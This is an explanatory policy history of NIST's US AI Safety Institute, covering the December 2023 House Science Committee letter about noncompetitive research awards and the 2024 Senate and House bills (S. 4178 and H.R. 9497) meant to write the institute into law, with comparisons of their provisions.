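# Congress and NIST's AI Safety Institute: the 2023 oversight letter and the bills to put the institute into law

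## The institute's beginnings and the December 2023 letter about its research awards

The US AI Safety Institute was an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Its job was to work out how to test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. NIST develops test methods, reference data and technical standards, which companies mostly adopt by choice. It is not a regulator and has no power to keep an AI model off the market. Congress gave NIST a role in AI with the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and in January 2023 the agency published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI.

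Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute on November 1, 2023, while she was in Britain for the UK government's AI Safety Summit. Two days earlier, President Joe Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, and people often confuse the two events. In section 4.1 of the order, Biden told the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, to write guidelines for safe AI development and for red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws), and to start work on benchmarks for AI capabilities, all within 270 days. The order does not mention an AI safety institute, although the members of Congress whose letter is the main subject of this section wrote that it directs NIST to establish one. The mistake is easy to make because the department set up the institute to carry out this work and announced it as a step taken at Biden's direction. Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M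 for NIST AI research* (2024) is closer, tracing the institute to the British summit.

After the 2024 election, Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* reported that much of NIST's new direction stemmed from an order that Donald Trump had pledged to repeal. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The institute remained, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

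However, no statute established the institute. A Commerce Secretary had set it up under NIST's general powers, and a later one could rename, shrink or close it. It had no mission fixed by law, no statutory duties that Congress could hold it to and no funding level of its own. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* is one of many calls for Congress to authorize the institute permanently and staff it with well-paid, nonpartisan experts. Writing a body into statute when it has so far existed only by executive decision is usually called "codifying" it.

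An authorization is a law that creates a body or program and may cap its funding. The money comes from an appropriation, usually for one fiscal year at a time, so Congress can authorize a program without funding it. Congress can also fund an office it never authorized, as it did for the institute in 2024.

A member of either chamber could introduce a bill to put the institute into law. The bill would then go to the committee that oversees NIST, which is the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology in the House (the House Science Committee) and the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation in the Senate (the Senate Commerce Committee). If the chair takes up a bill, the committee meets to amend it and vote on it, which is called a markup. Sometimes the committee replaces the whole text with a new one, known as a substitute. A bill that wins the vote is "ordered reported" to the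 full chamber, though the formal report may follow months later. Both chambers then have to pass identical text, and the president has to accept it or Congress has to override a veto. All of this must happen within a single two-year Congress. The 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025, and every unfinished bill died that day. To try again, a sponsor has to introduce a new bill, which gets a new number.

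### Awards without a competition

The leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, on December 14, 2023, six weeks after Harris's announcement. Frank Lucas, an Oklahoma Republican, chaired the committee, and Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, was its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. The chairs and ranking members of two subcommittees also signed: Mike Collins (Republican, Georgia) and Haley Stevens (Democrat, Michigan) of Research and Technology, and Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) and Valerie Foushee (Democrat, North Carolina) of Investigations and Oversight. Obernolte later became the House member most closely tied to putting the office into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) covers his 2026 bill.

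Lucas and Lofgren had backed NIST's AI work before the letter. At a June 2023 hearing, recorded in the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), both traced that work to the 2020 act, which their committee had written. Lucas counted the agency's risk framework and its skill in precise measurement among the drivers of "critical advances" in AI. The first witness was Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a large policy research organization that was at the center of the dispute over the letter six months later.

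The members' first complaint was about procedure. The institute planned to fund extramural research, which is research done by outside organizations. Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* (2023) gives the fullest account of how the committee learned of this. According to Lucas's spokesperson, Heather Vaughan, NIST personnel told committee staff on November 2 that the agency intended to make AI safety grants to two outside groups. Vaughan said there had been no apparent competition, no public posting and no notice of funding opportunity, the document an agency normally uses to invite applications. NIST did not mention the grants at a public listening session about the institute on November 17 or when it briefed congressional staff on December 11. Vaughan said these two omissions raised the members' concern.

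Also on November 2, NIST publicly invited organizations to join the institute's consortium through a notice in the Federal Register (2023). The consortium was a group of companies, universities and others who would work with NIST on AI measurement. Interested organizations could send a letter of interest by web form, email or post. The deadline was December 2, according to ANSI's *NIST Issues Call for Participants in New AI Safety Consortium* (2023). Organizations that NIST accepted would sign a cooperative research and development agreement, for which NIST had a standard template.

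Comparing the consortium with the research awards is a little unfair to NIST, because joining a consortium is different from winning a grant. Under a cooperative research and development agreement, a federal laboratory can share staff, equipment and know-how with its partner but cannot give it money. Grants follow other rules, which allow an agency to pick a single recipient without a competition if it can justify the choice. The 270-day deadline might have given NIST a justification. Still, the contrast supports the members' point, because NIST had an open process for partners who would get no federal money but apparently had none for the two recipients who would.

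Although the letter was sharp, the members asked only for a staff briefing on the institute's process and on how it would use its funds, and did not ask NIST to cancel the awards. Rep. Valerie Foushee's office described the request the next day in *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023).

### The quality of AI safety research

The second complaint was much broader and concerned the whole field from which NIST would choose its grantees. The members wrote that findings in AI safety research are "often self-referential" and have not been revised in response to expert criticism. They saw no agreement in the field on its scope, categories or definitions. In a passage that Politico quoted, they accused outside groups of hiding "behind secrecy" and failing to give evidence for their claims. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in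 NIST's new AI grant funding* lists the kinds of work they did not want NIST to fund: research that does little to reduce risk, evaluation methods that lack validity, and results that companies keep secret.

The members also wrote that building a new set of evaluations, with suitable metrics and able to hold up across successive generations of language models, "could itself take years," even before anyone looked at how people use the models in particular industries. Biden had given NIST 270 days for its guidelines. The members were in effect telling the agency that the science could not be done on the president's schedule, and that it should put the science first.

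The letter faults other people's evidence, but its own footnotes are uneven. Note 3 cites *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a March 2023 paper in which Microsoft researchers tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on tasks in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and other subjects. They concluded that it could reasonably be seen as an early, incomplete form of artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the breadth of human ability. The members present this claim as debunked. Note 4, which is supposed to show this, cites *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a 2023 paper by three Stanford researchers.

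The Stanford paper is about "emergent abilities", skills that seem to be absent in smaller models and then appear abruptly in larger ones. The researchers argued that the abruptness often comes from how the models are scored. Suppose a model gets credit for a five-digit answer only if all five digits are right. If it gets each digit right half the time, it scores about 3 percent. If a larger model gets each digit right nine times out of ten, it scores about 59 percent. The underlying skill improved steadily, but the score makes it look like a leap, which disappears under a metric that gives partial credit. The researchers showed this with arithmetic problems on models of the GPT-3 family, found the same pattern in published results on a large collection of language tasks, and produced artificial "emergence" in image models by choosing a suitable metric.

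None of this tests GPT-4 or the Microsoft team's claim about it, so note 4 does not debunk note 3. Whether abilities arrive suddenly or gradually as models grow is a separate question from how broad a finished model's abilities are. A model could acquire every skill in the *Sparks* paper gradually. The Stanford researchers also said they were not denying that large models can have emergent abilities.

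The members could have made a better argument. The Microsoft researchers called their approach somewhat subjective and informal, and conceded that it might not meet the standards of rigorous scientific evaluation. They had also used a version of the model that was unavailable to outsiders, which made the results hard to repeat. These weaknesses are close to what the members were complaining about. But the paper may not belong in a complaint about AI safety research at all, since it came from a company's research division and was mainly about what a model could do.

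The letter's other notable example is an October 2023 RAND report on whether language models could help someone plan a large biological attack. The members cited it as work that had not had robust review. RAND reviews its reports before publication, but it runs that review itself, and an academic journal's independent referees are a stronger check. The report was also interim. It described an experiment in which teams played attackers with or without a language model. The researchers' first impressions were that the models had not given explicit instructions for making a weapon, but that some of their answers could help with planning. When RAND published the full results in January 2024, the plans from teams with a language model were not significantly more workable than those from teams with only the internet.

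This example is stronger than the first. Policy based on the October impressions would have rested on something more alarming than the final data, which fairly illustrates why the members did not want the work rushed. The example also counts somewhat in RAND's favor, because its researchers ran a comparison with a control group and published a result that gave little support to the claim that AI was already making such attacks easier.

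### RAND and NIST's answer

The members did not name the two groups that NIST had in mind. Politico reported that RAND was one of them, citing two anonymous sources with knowledge of the matter, an AI researcher and an AI policy professional at a major technology company. The identification is plausible, and the RAND footnote is a further hint, but nobody at NIST, RAND or the committee confirmed it on the record. Vaughan would neither confirm nor deny it and did not identify the second group. Lofgren's spokesperson declined to comment. NIST's spokesperson would not say whether RAND had come up in the November 2 briefing, and RAND did not respond to Politico's questions about a partnership.

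RAND was a sensitive choice because of its funding and connections. Earlier in 2023 it had received more than $15 million in AI and biosecurity grants from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy was a major funder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many of its members think advanced AI could threaten human survival, and Politico counted Matheny among the movement's adherents. Senior RAND staff had also given extensive input on Executive Order 14110. If the report was right, an organization that had helped shape NIST's new assignment was about to receive money for carrying it out, and no other organization had been able to apply.

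Critics of the movement told Politico that its fears about catastrophe lack evidence and draw regulators away from harms that AI already causes. The technology-company source said the committee objected because it cares about measurement science, NIST's own field, and the people who study existential risk have no benchmarks and so do not do measurement science. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher who had testified beside Matheny in June, argued by email that whoever decides what is most important to measure also gets to define what "AI governance" means, and can pass off a political choice as a scientific one.

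The remark about benchmarks was true of much writing on existential risk in 2023, but it fits poorly with the RAND biology study, which was an attempt to measure something. It is also a strange reason to keep NIST away from the subject, since a measurement agency's job is to find measures where none exist. Chowdhury's argument is harder to answer. Someone has to choose what the government will measure first, and that choice involves values however good the laboratory work is. An open competition does not remove this problem, but it lets people with other priorities make their case and leaves a record of why the agency preferred one proposal to another. Both the procedural complaint and the scientific one therefore support open competition, but the procedural one is stronger because it holds whether or not RAND's research was any good.

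NIST's spokesperson took a conciliatory tone, telling Politico that the agency was "exploring options for a competitive process" for cooperative research connected to the institute and had made no determinations. That is hard to reconcile with Vaughan's account of November 2, when NIST staff reportedly spoke of two intended recipients. The agency may have changed its plans after the letter, or the committee's staff may have mistaken an early idea for a decision, but the public statements do not show which.

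NIST promised the members an answer "through the appropriate channels," according to a WIRED story that AIPressRoom reposted. On December 19, according to the same story, NIST asked outside experts and companies for advice on evaluating and red-teaming AI models. The story leaves open whether this was a response to the letter. It probably was not, since NIST needed the comments anyway for tasks that Biden had assigned to it in October.

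### Who should do the research, and with what money

The institute could have resolved the dispute by doing more of the research itself. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a panel of outside experts that advises the president, recommended something similar that same month. In *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023), the panel wrote that the institute needed the resources both to set the research agenda and to conduct key parts of the research, as part of a neutral, independent agency. NAIAC also urged speed, as much of the executive order depended on what the institute produced and the deadlines were short.

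But an in-house program needs staff, and NIST was short of money. Politico called the agency "notoriously resource-strapped" and thought it would almost certainly need outside researchers. The institute was announced after the 2024 fiscal year began, so its first dedicated funding would have to come from the spending bills Congress was still negotiating that winter.

In January 2024 four senators, Republicans Todd Young and Mike Rounds and Democrats Martin Heinrich and Maria Cantwell, asked the leaders of the Senate Appropriations Committee for $10 million to set up the institute. In their letter, which Young's office published, they wrote that they understood that NIST would spend the money on more staff, faster work on testing environments, coordination with the private sector, and joint research partnerships. Joint research partnerships were the kind of spending that had alarmed the House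 Science Committee a month earlier.

On February 22, 2024, ten weeks after the December letter, Stevens and Obernolte led a letter asking the House Appropriations Committee for the same $10 million for the institute. Lofgren signed it too, along with three members who had not signed in December. *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024), from Stevens's office, presents the request as a matter of American leadership in AI. Half of the members who had criticized NIST over its research awards were thus asking Congress to give the institute its first dedicated money. They evidently wanted the institute to exist and to be more careful about whom it paid.

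Congress gave the institute $10 million in March, in the appropriations package for fiscal year 2024. The senators welcomed it as "initial funding" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. It was a small sum for an office meant to examine the products of some of the richest companies in the world. Congress had also funded the institute's first year without passing a law to authorize it, so no statute defined its purpose, set out how it should choose the researchers it funded, or required it to exist.

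## The Senate bill of 2024: the Future of AI Innovation Act

Senator Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, introduced the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act (S. 4178) on April 18, 2024, to write the institute into law. Congress had given the institute $10 million the month before. The bill's first cosponsors were Todd Young (Republican, Indiana), John Hickenlooper (Democrat, Colorado) and Marsha Blackburn (Republican, Tennessee). Senators reintroduced a version of it in 2026 as S. 3952.

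The 2024 bill has three texts: the one Cantwell introduced in April, the substitute she and Young wrote for the July markup, and the version the committee sent to the full Senate in December. The official print, U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), contains the first and the last. Any of the three would have stopped a Commerce Secretary from closing or renaming the institute without asking Congress, but the July substitute gave the institute much less to do than the April text.

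### The April version

Section 101 would have required NIST's director to establish an Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute within a year, although NIST was already running one. The director would have appointed its head, who could have hired as many full-time staff as the work needed. The bill would also have doubled, from 15 to 30, the number of technical experts NIST could hire under a special authority to set their pay, and extended that authority to the end of 2035.

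The institute would have done measurement research on the safety, reliability, security and capabilities of AI models. It would have worked with other agencies and companies on regular capability evaluations, including red-teaming when its head thought it appropriate. Its other tasks would have included studying how foundation models (general-purpose models that others adapt) behave after retraining, developing ways for agencies to track incidents in which AI caused harm, and writing guidelines on labeling AI-generated content.

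Under the bill, companies could ignore the guidelines and decline to have their models tested, and the institute would assess the effects of AI systems from public information or from what companies volunteered. The sponsors also added a clause denying NIST's director any new enforcement authority.

The April text touched on the complaint about research awards in the House Science Committee's December letter. It would have let the institute's head make contracts, grants and cooperative agreements with outside bodies, and accept gifts, though not from foreign governments. The institute was to fund research on testing methods "in a transparent manner" and "with rigorous scientific merit." This wording seems to respond to the complaint, but the bill did not require a competition, so NIST could still have picked a single recipient if it did so openly.

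### What Cantwell and Young cut and added

In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2024), Cantwell and Young moved the institute into NIST's governing statute and shortened the deadline from a year to 90 days. They also deleted the provision for a head of the institute, its separate hiring power, its power to make grants and accept gifts, and the clause on funding research. Any grants would have had to be made under NIST's general powers, with no new rules about competition.

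The substitute narrowed the institute's mission to helping companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. It removed measurement research, regular capability evaluations and incident tracking from the institute's list of functions. The institute would still assess AI systems and work on metrics, but its role in red-teaming changed from helping to perform the tests, as in the April text, to "supporting" them. Section 104 still mentions a "Director of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute," probably because the drafters missed the reference when they removed the job.

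The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, said in its clause-by-clause *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) that the lack of a named leader could hinder decisions, especially in the first year. The group also wanted the AI Safety Institute to do its own red-teaming, because the institute could bring expertise that companies are unlikely to have in-house. Both criticisms are fair, and the April version of the bill would have met them. But the group mistakenly treated 30 as the limit on the institute's staff. That number limits only the technical experts NIST can hire under a special authority, not ordinary hires.

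None of the three texts authorized a sum for the institute, while that year's House bill, H.R. 9497, authorized $10 million. Congress could still have funded the institute, as it had in March, but a later administration could have complied with S. 4178 by keeping only a few staff under the institute's name.

The largest addition was a set of confidentiality rules. Any information a company gave the institute and deemed confidential would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records. Only the company and the institute could see it, though NIST could share combined information with identifying details removed.

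Such rules make sense because testing is voluntary, and a company is unlikely to hand over an unreleased model if its competitors can request the files. The Future of Life Institute accepted that, but asked for an exception so the AI Safety Institute could share information with the Defense and Homeland Security departments. It also wanted a definition of "deidentified" that would not hide the names of models. The missing exception is a serious gap. On a literal reading, the AI Safety Institute could not give the Pentagon a company's confidential material even if that material showed that the company's model could help someone build a weapon.

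Cantwell and Young also weakened the reporting duties. Their April bill called for the institute's head to report to Congress within a year on how the institute and the testing programs were being carried out. Under the substitute, that report would cover only the testing programs. NIST would also report to Congress every year on what the outside partners in the institute's consortium had contributed. No clause required an account of what the institute itself had done or spent, although the House members had asked about something close to that in December.

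### Testbeds, prizes and data

Much of the bill covered other subjects, most importantly a program of testbeds, which are facilities for testing AI systems in a controlled and repeatable way. NIST would run the program with the Energy Department, whose national laboratories have powerful computers and can do classified work. The program would give priority to testing for dangers such as autonomous cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Companies could volunteer their foundation models for testing.

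The April version of the bill put the institute's head in charge of this voluntary testing, in coordination with the Energy Department, and allowed public reports on the findings. The July version gave the job to NIST and the Energy Department jointly, with no named role for the institute, and dropped the public reports. It also required NIST to reimburse the laboratories for computing and expertise unless NIST obtained a waiver, but provided no new money for this. The program's confidentiality clause lets only the company and NIST see confidential material, which would apparently shut the Energy Department out of part of a program it was supposed to help run.

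The sponsors also wanted prize competitions on subjects from chip design to ship propulsion and fentanyl detection, better public datasets for training and testing AI, and a larger American role in international standards. Here too they mostly turned duties into options:

| Provision | April version | July substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Testbeds | NIST leads and starts within 180 days | NIST and the Energy Department lead jointly and start within a year; the program ends after seven years |
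| Prize competitions | Agencies must create them and announce at least three investments, such as prizes, within a year of a priority list | Agencies may create them; the program ends after five years |
| Public datasets | The White House science office picks 20 priorities; agencies must offer grants or other incentives if Congress provides money | The office still picks 20, but agencies have no duty to fund them |
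| International standards | Commerce, State and the White House science office seek a coalition on common AI standards, including safety standards | NIST seeks coalitions to support standards work led by the private sector and to promote American standards abroad |
| Study of regulation | Congress's audit office reports on rules that impede AI innovation and on agencies' difficulties in enforcing them | The part on enforcement is gone |

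### The case for the bill at the July markup

The committee took up the bill on July 31, 2024, after several postponements. The sponsors presented it mainly as a way to keep the United States ahead in AI. In the committee's release, *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*, Cantwell described an institute that was already developing voluntary guidelines and tests, and said that the testbeds would help with new materials and scientific discoveries. In its summary of the bill in the same release, the committee promised "rigorous testing for advanced AI models" by the institute, which fits the April text better than the version it had just approved.

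Senator Marsha Blackburn hardly mentioned the institute in her case for S. 4178. In *Commerce Committee Passes Blackburn, Cantwell, Young Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2024), she emphasized testbeds at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in her state, the search for regulatory barriers, and the use of AI against fentanyl smuggling. A senator could evidently support the bill without caring much about AI safety, which may be why the sponsors included so many other provisions.

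More than 45 organizations, including companies and AI safety advocates, had written to the committee's leaders two days earlier. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute* quotes their warning that without such a body the country "risks ceding leadership to other countries" that were developing their own AI metrics and standards. They also argued that safety builds trust in AI, which leads people to adopt it. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft were among the companies endorsing the bill that week, according to Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy.

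The sponsors had another reason to hurry. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, noted that the Republican Party had just adopted a platform that promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and that the institute's future was in doubt without a statute.

### Cruz's objections

Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's ranking member, saw the industry's enthusiasm as part of the problem. His opening statement, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, describes a cycle in which wealthy AI entrepreneurs exaggerate the dangers of their products, which he called "all theoretical." Their companies then place former employees in government to write the rules, and applaud when the government creates a bureaucracy to apply them. Cruz called this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry gains control of its regulators. He predicted that it would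 protect large companies from competition, pull the United States toward the European model and help China. He argued that Congress should instead pass AI laws that were "incremental and targeted."

On S. 4178, MeriTalk quotes him as objecting to a "radical AI Safety Institute" in the hands of "White House political officials and members of big tech." The objection had some basis, since the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had come from the White House, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had once worked at OpenAI.

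The charge of heavy-handed regulation is weaker, because S. 4178 did not require any company to submit a model or follow a guideline. Cruz's example of a well-targeted law was his own Take It Down Act. It may be a better law, but it is more coercive, since it would require online platforms to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent.

He was more persuasive when he complained that Biden had told NIST to guide other agencies and industry in developing standards "by which to regulate AI." Voluntary standards can become requirements once a regulator or a court treats them as the measure of reasonable care, and large companies can send more people to the meetings where experts write the standards. Cantwell and Young's substitute had no clause to prevent this.

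Supporters mostly answered that the work would be voluntary. Cantwell and Young both stressed voluntary standards, and Hickenlooper said that the bill would strengthen the institute without causing the country to lose its lead. None of them addressed the accusation of regulatory capture in the statements they published after the vote.

### The amendments and the vote

Cruz had filed dozens of amendments, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024). One, which had no cosponsors, would have replaced the entire bill with a ten-year moratorium on AI regulations contained in Biden's order or in the AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the White House published in 2022. He also wanted Congress to approve all major AI rules from the Commerce Department, and he wanted the White House to forbid agencies from promoting certain ideas about race and sex.

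The reported bill leaves out the moratorium and the approval requirement but includes the part on race and sex as section 304. The section would give the president a week after enactment to prohibit any federal policy that encourages one of 13 listed concepts. MeriTalk mentioned two, that one race or sex is superior to another and that the United States is fundamentally racist or sexist. The last four matter more for the institute because they concern AI directly. Agencies could not recommend that developers design AI systems to prevent disparate impacts (unequal effects on groups such as races or sexes), change training data for that purpose, or check for such effects before release. They also could not recommend federal reviews of developers' data for bias or misinformation. NIST's guidance treated bias as one of the risks of generative AI, so section 304 would have restricted the agency's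 existing work as well as the institute's future work.

Transformer reported that several of Cruz's amendments passed. A new section on "temporary fellows" was probably another of his amendments, since it closely matches his complaint about companies placing people in government. The section would require anyone working on AI under the act who was not a federal employee to certify that they would not perform tasks reserved for officials. Inspectors general would audit each year who was paying these workers.

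The committee also adopted an amendment from Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, that barred China from the coalitions on standards until the US Trade Representative found that it had kept its World Trade Organization commitments. Another new clause denied the institute's resources to entities under the control or influence of the Chinese, Russian, Iranian or North Korean governments. The Future of Life Institute objected that Budd's rule could impede technical cooperation on safety. But the rule covers only the new coalitions, and Americans could still work in international standards bodies that include China.

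The committee also added a nonprofit Foundation for Standards and Metrology, which would raise private money to support NIST. NIST could transfer between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year to it from funds already authorized; these are the only dollar figures in the reported bill. The foundation could pay for fellowships and grants for outside researchers at NIST, and would have to disclose its donors. The bill would also require audits of arrangements in which private money supports people working at NIST.

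The committee approved the amended bill by voice vote, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024), so there is no count of the votes for and against. The committee's *Legislative Activities Report* (2025) lists 14 of its 27 members on the majority side. Republicans could not have adopted section 304 alone if every member had voted, so some Democrats must have accepted it or been absent.

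The committee ordered S. 4178 reported that day. By December the bill had eight cosponsors, including Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. Together with Cantwell, they were four Democrats, four Republicans and the independent Kyrsten Sinema. Cantwell reported the bill on December 18, 2024, in the form of the amended substitute, and the Senate placed it on its calendar as number 725 the same day (LegiList, 2024). She filed no written report, the document in which a committee normally explains a bill and its expected cost. This was usual for the committee, which filed only six in two years, but it left no official explanation of why the members had scaled back the institute between April and July.

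## The House bill of 2024, and why neither bill became law

On September 9, 2024, about six weeks after the Senate Commerce Committee approved S. 4178, Jay Obernolte introduced a much shorter bill in the House, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497). Its three cosponsors were Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who chaired the House's AI task force with Obernolte, and Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren, the leaders of the House Science Committee. The committee approved the bill two days later. Obernolte, Lucas and Lofgren had signed the December 2023 letter about NIST's research awards, and parts of the bill look like a response to the same worries.

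### The Center for AI Advancement and Reliability

As introduced by Obernolte, U.S. Congress' *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024) would have had NIST's director establish a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability and either run it or choose someone who would. The Center's first purpose was to advance the measurement science behind the "reliability, robustness, resilience, security, and safety" of AI. It would also have supported NIST's laboratories, worked with companies and others on voluntary standards, and helped governments, universities and the public understand the risks of AI.

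NIST's director had to meet these obligations only if Congress provided the money, and had no deadline. The bill said the Center's work "may include" evaluating AI systems and researching better test methods. It required the director to support research on AI risks "across several timescales," assess how AI could endanger the economy or national security, and avoid duplicating the work of NIST's laboratories. The mention of timescales left room for research on distant catastrophes, but the bill also specified "demonstrable safety risks," which is close to the December letter's demand for evidence.

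In its comparison of the two bills, the Future of Life Institute said the Center would conduct evaluations "including through red teaming." The bill mentioned red-teaming only as a subject for research on test methods, although the Center's general power to evaluate AI systems was probably broad enough to cover it.

The House bill would have given Congress more oversight of the Center than the Senate bill. It would have required NIST to send the two oversight committees a yearly summary of the Center's budget, along with its goals and the metrics for judging its work. NIST would also have had to hold the Center to existing rules on scientific integrity and let anyone, including members of the public, report violations anonymously.

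The bill contained no rules on how the Center should choose outside researchers to pay. It did not require a competition, a public notice or peer review, although three of its four original sponsors had complained nine months earlier that NIST seemed to be skipping these steps. Its closest provision referred to a 2021 law that makes applicants for federal research awards disclose their other research funding. Perhaps the sponsors thought the general rules on federal grants were enough once NIST had promised to explore a competitive process.

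One clause went well beyond the Senate bill by barring any federal, state, local or tribal agency from regulating a company using information that the company gave NIST for the Center's work. This was clearly meant to encourage companies to volunteer damaging test results, which they would hesitate to do if a regulator could use the results against them. The Future of Life Institute called the clause "highly risky" because it would apply even if the information revealed a danger that needed urgent action. The bill left regulators' own reporting requirements intact, so an agency with the power to demand the same data could still have done so. The wording doesn't make clear whether the agency could then have acted on data that NIST also held, and a company might have tried to shield a bad result by giving it to NIST first.

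The Center would have closed six years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. The bill authorized $10 million for fiscal year 2025 and nothing for later years.

### The markup and the dispute over money

The House Science Committee took up H.R. 9497 on September 11 as one of nine AI bills. Lucas said the bills "don't impose regulations and burdensome requirements." Obernolte stressed that the Center's standards would be voluntary and consensus-based, according to the transcript in Hendrix's *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* (2024).

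The committee adopted two amendments by voice vote. Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat, added labor organizations to the groups that would work with the Center and join its consortium. He noted that the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, already belonged to the institute's consortium. Haley Stevens added privacy and confidentiality to the Center's areas of focus, and Lofgren supported her, noting that generative AI systems can leak sensitive data.

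Stevens also proposed to strike the $10 million limit. She told the committee that Britain had put more than $100 million into its institute and that Canada had pledged $50 million. Lucas answered that $10 million matched the institute's 2024 appropriation and was "more than enough" for now, and that removing the figure would amount to a blank check. Stevens withdrew the amendment, saying she did not want to disrupt the committee's agenda.

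Some of Lucas's figures are doubtful. He said the bill authorized $10 million a year, but the text covered a single year. He also said that NIST had spent $5 million on all its AI work in fiscal 2024, which seems inconsistent with the $10 million that Congress had given the institute alone, though he may have been excluding the institute. FedScoop's *Legislation to codify NAIRR, authorize safety body among nine AI bills* reports that NIST had secured another $10 million in July from a federal fund for modernizing technology. The bill would therefore have authorized half of what Congress and the fund had provided in 2024, which supports Stevens's complaint.

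### Why "safety" left the name

No sponsor gave a reason at the markup for calling the new body a center for "advancement and reliability." Lofgren said the change disappointed her and might confuse people at home and abroad, even though the mission would stay the same. Lucas called the institute the center's "predecessor."

The most likely reason for the change is that "safety" had become an awkward word for Republicans. In December, Bloomberg Government quoted the policy researcher Dean Ball, who had written that many Republicans saw the AI safety movement as "a progressive cultural cause" or another attempt at censorship by large technology companies. Senator Todd Young, the lead Republican on S. 4178, said that month that he was "happy to call it something else." This is an inference about H.R. 9497, because both men commented after the markup and neither was explaining Obernolte's choice.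 The sponsors kept "safety" throughout the bill's text, so the change was probably about presentation.

### Endorsements and a comparison with the Senate bill

The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists 11 endorsers. Five are AI companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Cohere and Scale AI. The others are Carnegie Mellon University, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI, a trade association), and four groups that work on AI policy or testing: Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for AI Policy, Seed AI and Humane Intelligence. Rumman Chowdhury, who had criticized the reported choice of RAND in 2023, co-founded Humane Intelligence, so support for the bill extended beyond people who worry mainly about catastrophic risks.

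The companies had little to lose and would have gained a federal partner for testing. That partner could not have compelled them to share data, and regulators could not have used its findings from the companies' own submissions against them.

The two bills differed as follows. The right-hand column describes S. 4178 as the Senate committee amended it in July.

| | H.R. 9497 | S. 4178 |
|---|---|---|
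| Name | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute |
| Who establishes it | NIST's director, if Congress provides money; no deadline | NIST's director, within 90 days |
| Duties | May evaluate AI systems and research test methods; must assess threats to economic and national security | Assesses AI systems, supports red-teaming, and develops security tools and ways to label AI-generated content |
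| Consortium | Points out gaps in the Center's work; NIST reports on members' contributions once, within two years | Consults with the director at least quarterly; NIST reports on members' contributions every year |
| Money | $10 million authorized for fiscal 2025 | No sum authorized for the institute |
| Outside grants | No grant power of its own and no rule requiring competition | The same, but a new foundation could pay for grants to outside researchers at NIST |
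| Publication | No duty to publish test results | Publishes security tools and guidance; companies' confidential material is exempt from public-records requests |
| Companies' information | No agency may use it to regulate the company that supplied it | Only the company and the institute may see confidential material |
| Other contents | Two more years, to 2029, for NIST's special hiring authority | Testbeds, prizes, datasets, standards coalitions, the foundation, and limits on federal policies about AI bias |
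| End date | Six years after enactment | None for the institute |

Both bills would have protected companies that cooperated. The House sponsors wanted to protect them from regulators, while the senators wanted to protect them from competitors and from members of the public who might request the files. A company could reasonably have wanted both protections.

Committee staff treated the differences between the bills as minor. A spokesperson for the Republican majority told FedScoop that the House version was "stripped down" and left out testbeds, prizes and international collaboration because these were already core NIST activities. This was not entirely accurate, since H.R. 9497 did allow the Center to work with foreign partners. Democratic staff thought the biggest differences concerned the mission's focus on safety and misuse, but said there was "nothing we can't address in conference,"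 meaning negotiations between the two chambers. Six weeks earlier, the Senate committee had added Ted Cruz's restrictions on federal AI policy concerning race and sex, which would presumably have been the hardest part for House Democrats to accept.

### The campaign to pass a bill by the end of the year

On September 17, Obernolte said that funding NIST's work on AI testing and evaluation standards was one of his priorities, according to the Lexington Institute's *Lame Duck AI Legislation Gets Some Life*. By then the top leaders of the House and Senate were considering a larger AI package for the lame duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress.

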